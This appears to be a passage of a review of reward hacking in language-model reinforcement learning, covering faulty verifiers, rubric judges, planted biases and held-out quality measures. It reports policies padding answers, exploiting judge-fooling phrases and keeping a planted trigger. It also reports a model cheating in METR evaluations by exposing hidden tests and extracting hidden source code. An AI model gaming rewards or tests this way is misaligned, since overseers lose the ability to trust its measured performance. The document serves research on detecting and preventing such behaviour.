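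Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier studies disagreed. A phrase that fools a judge on any prompt is a widely shared error, whereas a faulty program that passes one problem's tests is not. The idea still needs testing on large models, but it implies that when someone repairs a verifier, which errors they remove may matter as well as how many. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

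### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

For most tasks outside mathematics, researchers cannot compute the true quality of every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The model being trained has to state the program's decision and cite the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a second program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is how fully the answer covers a set of features that was enough to settle the decision.

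Arunkumar and colleagues weakened this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version. The exact verifier scored every answer in the background. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is the chance that it scores the worse of two answers higher, with a tie counting as half. The policy's true score was 0.73 before reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the exact verifier and four of the weakened ones.

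| What the reward checks | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and exact reasons | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 in two runs |
| Reasons, but without distinguishing three similar features | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 in two runs |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.69 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67 |
| Decision only | 50% | 0.71 |

The policy could exploit the check on whether the cited features settle the decision by citing extra features, because these never lowered the reward. If three features matter and an answer cites those three and five others, recall is perfect but precision is 3/8. The true score, which combines the two, is 0.55, while the faulty reward is at its maximum. The policy learned to do this, and late in training one answer cited eight features when three settled the decision. It received a reward of 0.94, although its true score was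 0.67.

The decision-only reward had by far the highest selection error but did slightly less damage. The policy's decisions were almost always right, so nearly every answer earned full reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal, and the policy stopped learning before it could learn anything bad. Learning slowed when the verifier made random mistakes about which features an answer cited. A language-model judge caused no clear harm on this task.

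A developer could run the same kind of check before training, using pairs of answers whose relative quality is known. Arunkumar and colleagues found that three measurements together predicted which kind of failure would follow: the selection error, whether the verifier tends to score answers too high or too low, and how often the reward is already at its maximum in a short trial. The measurements did not predict how large the failure would be. The padding reward did damage in all 10 replication runs, clearly in 7, but the amount varied, and the researchers tried and failed to explain why.

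### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone is not enough to detect exploitation, even if it contains every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient.

Suppose a verifier accepts two answers to a prompt, A and B, and exactly one is correct. The verifier gives the same verdicts whichever one it is, so the policy's updates and the rest of the training record are also the same. A method that makes A less common removes errors if A is wrong, but removes correct answers if A is right. Therefore, no method that relies only on the record, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

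The theorem covers every pattern of correctness that fits the verdicts, but developers can usually rule many of them out. They know that an empty answer does not solve an equation, and they would be suspicious if every answer began with the same odd phrase. The theorem's point is that this knowledge must come from outside the verifier.

Moya and colleagues propose to supply outside knowledge by auditing some of the accepted answers to establish whether they are really correct. An extra term in each training update then makes the errors found less likely and correct answers more likely. This works only if the term outweighs the verifier's reward for the errors. In a test with a language model, reward was rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend. Auditing takes labour, and because audited answers influence training, they cannot double as a held-out measure.

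### Correcting for random errors

If a developer knows both error rates and the errors are random, arithmetic can undo their average effect. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces each verdict r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.29 and for a fail to −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this adjustment, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected value directly to the update. The correction divides by J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, so when J is small it magnifies chance variation and any mistake in the estimated rates.

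Their forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate, b. It gives a passing answer a weight of b and a failing one a weight of b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so on average the update makes only wrong answers less likely. To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers, a step they call an appeal.

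They tested this with a rule-based mathematics checker and four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone. Appeals that overturned rejections with no correction did worse than the checker alone for three of the four models. Another study that Gupta and Joshi review found that overturning rejections in this way raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. That study did not report how many wrong answers the appeals let through.

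Cai and colleagues also made false negatives depend on the answer's format, with a rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without correction scored 17.6%, down from 20.3% before training. With the forward correction it scored 31.9%, so the method can handle some errors that are not random.

Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against exploitable false positives. In the example with the phrase, both corrections would still give a higher value to a wrong answer that contains the phrase than to one that doesn't, so training would still make the phrase more common. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on their wrong reference answers even when they supplied the true error rates.

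### Stricter checks

Requiring an answer to pass two verifiers reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose each verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. Together they accept only 1% of wrong answers but reject 36% of correct ones. J falls from 0.70 to 0.63, so if errors were purely random, the second verifier would slow learning and cost more. It is worth adding when the policy could learn to exploit one verifier's false positives, provided the same exploit does not work on both.

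That condition is hard to meet with language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. Researchers have tested ways of combining judges on fixed answers, but not in reinforcement learning.

A check designed for a known loophole can work better, though it does nothing about other loopholes. In the logic puzzles where policies listed labels instead of finding a rule, a verifier that also tested equivalent versions of each puzzle kept the reward close to true performance.

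Another option is to give the language model less to judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated phone, such as sending messages and updating a calendar. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with actions people specified in advance. It requires an exact match for fixed details such as identifiers, and uses a language model only for flexible text, with added checks against attempts to hack it. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those it passed were correct, compared with 53% for a language-model judge alone. However, people have to write out the right actions for every task, and these figures do not show how accurate the verifier would be on a policy trained to pass it.

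More accurate checking does not always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model-based checker far more accurate than a common rule-based one, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Using a model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

### Repairing the verifier

Developers can also find and fix a verifier's mistakes. For software tests, Zhang describes an audit that needs only 16 answers per problem from the untrained model. It counts how many answers pass the original tests but fail a larger set. This count predicted which problems would give false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test sets removes about half of the false rewards. But an audit of the untrained model can miss errors that the policy starts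 to make only later.

In Gupta and Joshi's review, the best test of a defence for judges used exploitable errors that had ruined training. Researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge, retrained the judge to reject them, and trained policies against the repaired version. False positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search found other strings that the repaired judge accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so a developer would probably have to repeat the search as the policy changed. The experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi count just seven studies that have tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

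A developer with a trusted but expensive verifier can use it for some of the training steps. When Egashira and colleagues tried this on their planted errors, using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but the runs that collapsed needed it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted every answer and only the steps with the perfect verifier still taught them arithmetic.

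## Rubrics: expert criteria applied by a model

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether medical advice suits the patient. For such tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each of them. The model makes a series of narrow decisions instead of one overall judgment, and people can read and dispute each decision.

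*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, in which one fixed set of written principles guides a model's feedback on every prompt. A rubric, by contrast, is usually written for a single prompt. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations. Training takes many thousands of prompts, so developers often have language models write the criteria, as with the RubricHub collection.

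### From criteria to a reward

Let criterion k have a weight w_k, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

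An answer earns points for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones.

Suppose a user writes that their father has sudden chest pain spreading to his left arm. A doctor might set three criteria: 6 points for telling the user to call an ambulance now, 3 points for naming other signs of a heart attack, and −3 points for suggesting they wait to see whether the pain passes.

| Answer | Ambulance (+6) | Other signs (+3) | Waiting (−3) | Reward |
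|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges an ambulance and names other signs | met | met | avoided | 12/12 = 1 |
| Only urges an ambulance | met | not met | avoided | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Only names other signs | not met | met | avoided | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| Names other signs and suggests waiting | not met | met | not avoided | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Discusses something else | not met | not met | avoided | 3/12 = 0.25 |

HealthBench subtracts points when a negative criterion applies and divides the result by the positive points alone, so the last two answers would score zero. For any one prompt, this scoring method only shifts and rescales the same reward, so GRPO would compute the same advantages unless the developer clipped negative scores to zero.

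The reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric lacks one. If the third answer added "see a doctor if it gets worse", an inaccurate judge might credit the ambulance criterion and raise the reward from 0.5 to 1. Even an accurate judge would give full marks to an answer that urged an ambulance only after ten paragraphs of dubious claims about drugs, because no criterion covers the delay or the dubious claims.

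### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiments to separate these two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, using RubricHub's criteria. In each field, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers on the same criteria, so any difference between the scores came from the judges. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

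Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

$$\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. A credit counted toward the rate only if no panel member dissented, so the true rates may be higher.

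The untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria, so the judge gave few correct credits, roughly 18 for every 10 wrong ones. That explains how the starting rate could be 39% when the judge wrongly credited only 10% of the medical criteria in the earlier comparison.

The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so wrong credits were accumulating. The later rise in the exploitation rate therefore cannot be due only to real improvements running out while the judge's errors continued at the same pace, though that could be part of the cause. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

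Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits in a sentence, then grouped the explanations into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts. An answer might say to call an ambulance but not to stay with the patient, although the criterion required both.
- In 35%, it credited something the answer left unstated, such as the reason for calling an ambulance when the criterion required one.
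- In 29%, it accepted something related but different, such as "see a doctor" in place of "call an ambulance".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The weak judge was already instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so clearer instructions alone may not solve the problem.

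As an outside check, the researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The policy trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that this loss was 25% of the earlier gain, although their published scores give 19%. The other policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. Training against the weak judge therefore still improved the score on this test, and the harm came from training for too long.

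The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did. All four scored between 79 and 81 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores support the ranking of the weak and strong judges, but they also mean the panel may share some of the strong judge's errors.

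### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Three panel verdicts on every criterion are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric C along with the prompt x and had it write answers. They then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}\right]$$

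Δ is the self-internalisation gap. If removing the rubric halves the probability of a typical token, the gap is about −0.69. A gap of zero would mean that the policy writes the same way with or without the rubric, so it has absorbed what the criteria require.

The gap is a reasonable target because the policy writes well by the panel's standard when given the criteria. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when given the rubric, whereas the policy trained against the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it.

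In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop, though measuring it requires some extra sampling. But the gap only measures how close the policy has come to answers written for the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a fault that the rubric omits.

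### Faults that no criterion covers

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained against the strong judge with the original model's. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained policy |
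|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The criteria explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material, and no criterion had a negative weight. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Meeting more inclusion criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims, so the policy may have made more errors mainly by writing more.

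The size of the preference for the original model is uncertain. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. This standard is reasonable for medicine, but it counts against the kind of answer the rubric encouraged. No doctors took part in this comparison, and the researchers trained only one policy for each combination of field and judge.

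A stronger judge still reduced the loss of quality. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Whether the fault lies in the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes this second failure to adding up points, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In the chest-pain example, an answer that never mentions an ambulance still earns half marks.

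The researchers first tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it at all.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and scored it for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

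The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it. With q_i equal to 1 if an answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and W_k for the total weight of group k, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

If the ambulance and waiting criteria in the chest-pain example form one group worth 9 points, the score for the answer that only names other signs falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the score for the irrelevant answer falls from 0.25 to zero.

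| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with answers held to half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria cannot be the only cause of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. It still adds up the scores of its groups, so padding can still raise the total, and the policy's answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's.

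The two explanations are compatible. Grouping stops easy criteria from making up for a failure on a crucial one in the same group, but it cannot penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't list. A model trained only to imitate RubricHub's example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. For these medical prompts, imitation may have been a better use of the data than the rubric reward.

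Results also differed by subject. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain this rise, but they suggest that policies may work extra material into a piece instead of tacking it on.

### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds one known bias to an ordinary rubric score:

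$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. The researchers could track the rubric score separately and see when the policy began optimizing for the bonus instead.

Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with four planted preferences for each: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The policy exploited six of the eight. The odds ratio in the table compares how common each preferred feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good answers.

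| Task | Planted preference | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

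For comparison, the untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

Models began exploiting a feature sooner when it accompanied good answers, presumably because training was already reinforcing it. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that a trigger word can spread along with correct reasoning. Self-praise appeared last in both tasks but did the most damage, so a developer who tested for hacking only in the first few hundred steps would have missed it.

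Once exploitation had started, it spread faster for features the model could produce more easily. The required format spread most slowly. When simply asked for it, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. It detected all six cases, with a combined error of 120 steps, while simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three. Hacking occurred in all six runs, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted biases were also simpler than a real judge's, and the researchers used only one small policy.

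### Changing the criteria during training

Several proposed fixes aim to keep the policy from training against the same criteria throughout. The simplest is to leave some out at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) removed about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They removed the same criteria for all answers to a prompt so that the answers' rewards stayed comparable.

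They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check quality on other prompts. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
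| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Randomly removing criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the ordinary run's best score was 10 points higher than the average score late in the run with half the criteria removed. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training.

Random selection also does not correct the judge's errors. When the judge gives unjustified credit, the same answers still benefit on average over many selections. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added randomness slows the learning of habits that depend on a single criterion, but they present this only as an intuition.

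Removing criteria at random works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicates, because one copy can keep rewarding a habit after the other is gone. If each criterion has an independent one-half chance of removal, both copies of a duplicated requirement are removed only a quarter of the time. Removing or keeping the two together raises this to half, and this version gave better results in both fields.

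Giving more weight to the most informative criteria, those on which the sampled answers differed most, did not work as well. The final medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 from ordinary training. Yang and colleagues think this weighting may have concentrated training on the criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

Other methods rewrite the rubric as the policy changes. *CARE* (2026) likens this to refitting a reward model on new human comparisons, and distinguishes criteria with loopholes from rubrics that fail to cover a new kind of hack. In *AMARIS* (2026), when a language model detects exploitation, it rewords the criterion and adds a penalty that grows if the hack returns. These methods still depend on someone or something noticing the hack first. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, the criteria can drift from what the developer originally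 wanted.

Many of these methods add negative criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the developers of DR Tulu, a model for research tasks, kept generating new negative rules for hacks they detected during training. Yang and colleagues describe RIFL, which attaches the same list of known faults to every rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) instructs the model that writes its medical rubrics to include roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria.

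ProRubric measures what such rules add. Each of its groups ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. In the editing test, recommending a needless, risky test lowered the reward by 5.8 points with these clauses and by 1.4 with grouping alone. After training, however, the clauses improved appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. A negative rule can lower the reward for a known fault, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

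Negative rules also depend on the judge detecting the fault. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation, and the judge sometimes gave them high scores. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and withdrew credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. This check works against empty claims, but it can miss confident false statements because the judge can quote them as support.

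### Does it help if experts write the criteria?

Expert knowledge can improve a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), medical policies turned out better when the model that wrote the training criteria had access to reference answers. Experts also seem to pay more attention to what an answer should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria describing what to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight in the expert-written HealthBench, compared with 8.6% in the RubricHub-based rubrics they used for training.

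Models do not yet reproduce experts' criteria closely. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics shared little wording with human-written ones and only moderately resembled them in meaning. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports 92.7% consistency between a rubric-writing model and medical experts, but the experts chose their criteria from an automatically generated list, and GPT-4.1 scored the match. The figure shows that the model could imitate the experts' selection, but not that it would have produced the criteria they might have written themselves.

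A judge can misapply good criteria. The criteria in Yang and colleagues' medical test came from physicians, yet late in ordinary training GPT-4o-mini credited about 40% of them when Claude did not. Claude credited criteria that GPT-4o-mini did not at most about 3% of the time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar gap on the physicians' criteria for appropriateness. The share of these criteria on which a model related to the training judge passed answers that a stronger judge failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward.

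Those policies had trained on model-written criteria, so the results show that habits learned from one rubric can also fool a judge applying another. The planted-bias experiments tested expert criteria more directly, because the medical policies trained on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics. When the judge favoured self-praise, the policy ended 6.7 points below the untrained model. With the same criteria and no planted bias, it ended 4.6 points above the untrained model.

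## Held-out measures of real quality

The rubric experiments revealed wrong credits and bloated answers only because the researchers had other measures besides the training reward, including HealthBench and a panel of stronger models. A measure like this can reveal reward hacking if it meets three conditions:

1. It plays no part in the reward or in choosing what to train on.
2. Its errors differ from those of the scorer that supplies the reward.
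3. It tracks what users need.

Most of the usual candidates meet only one or two of these.

### Why new prompts are not enough

The standard check in machine learning is to test a model on new prompts and grade its answers the same way as in training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training prompts, but it does not reveal reward hacking, because a habit such as sounding confident earns the same undeserved reward on new prompts.

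The earlier example with independent noise, where half of a 2-point rise in the reward was error, shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose a held-out measure also equals quality plus an error, that this error has the same variance as the scorer's, and that the two errors have a correlation of c. When the reward rises by 2 points, the held-out measure rises on average by

$$1 + c$$

If c is zero, the measure shows the true gain of 1 point. If c is 1, as it is when the same scorer grades new prompts, the measure shows 2 points. If c is 0.5, it shows 1.5 points, so a third of the apparent improvement is false.

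Averaging many such measures does not help, because the average keeps the errors they share, as a reward-model ensemble does. If each measure has the same correlation c with the scorer, their average also rises by 1 + c.

### A second reward model

A second reward model trained on separate labels is an inexpensive held-out measure. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores rose together at first but later diverged, with the held-out model giving lower scores.

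That gap shows that a policy is exploiting errors peculiar to one reward model. But the same pool of labellers made both sets of comparisons, so both models could learn to overrate confident answers and give them similarly high scores. This objection doesn't apply to the gold reward model in the overoptimisation experiments, but only because the researchers treated its score as the truth.

### Panels of judges

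Developers also use panels of language models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), using nine models from seven companies. In the main test, each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

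For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The measured correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. It would have been worth nine if their errors were unrelated and one if they were identical. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the panel's worth above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

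When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On RewardBench, a set of answer comparisons, the best judge was right more often than the panel (95.5% compared with 92.7%), but a developer would need the correct answers to know which judge was best.

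Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between four and six votes by the same measure.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Three Gemini models were equivalent to 1.6, so the judges from different companies were no more independent than those from one.

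Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small models that anyone can download raised this to 3.8. But greater independence did not always improve accuracy. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

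Shared errors also affect statistical tests, because judges' votes on the same prompt aren't independent. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 prompts, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as 1,000 separate observations can overstate the evidence for a difference. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, such a test found a significant difference where a test that counted each prompt once did not.

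These studies measured how the judges' errors correlate on ordinary answers. To detect reward hacking, a developer needs to know how a panel's errors correlate with the training judge's on answers from the trained policy. There is some reason to expect a high correlation. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' answers also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a popular benchmark. The held-out score rose along with the reward, so it did not reveal the hacking.

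### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

For programming, a developer can withhold some tests from training. On larger withheld test sets, the 8-point reward advantage from leaky tests brought no gain in accuracy. But users also need code they can read, maintain and add to an existing project, and tests rarely check for that.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. Its *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project's official code.

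Four of those 15 solutions passed every hidden test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for a typical task. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

METR (2026) followed this in March with a larger comparison, in which four actual maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

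The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for their own inconsistency. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the problem.

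The gap between models was also smaller under human review than on the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 problems and its successor, Claude Opus 4, on 60. But maintainers accepted hardly any more of the newer model's patches, because many of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality.

The gap could have causes other than reward hacking. A model that had never trained on tests might write equally untidy code, and the agents could not revise their patches after feedback, whereas human programmers usually can. Better evidence of reward hacking would be a pass rate that rose during training while acceptance stayed flat or fell. METR found that, from one model to the next, acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had led the field at release.

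### When the model finds the hidden answers

A hidden test also has to stay hidden while the model takes it. In several of the 2025 runs, the agent found the human programmer's solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs.

METR (2026) had more trouble in June measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

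| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

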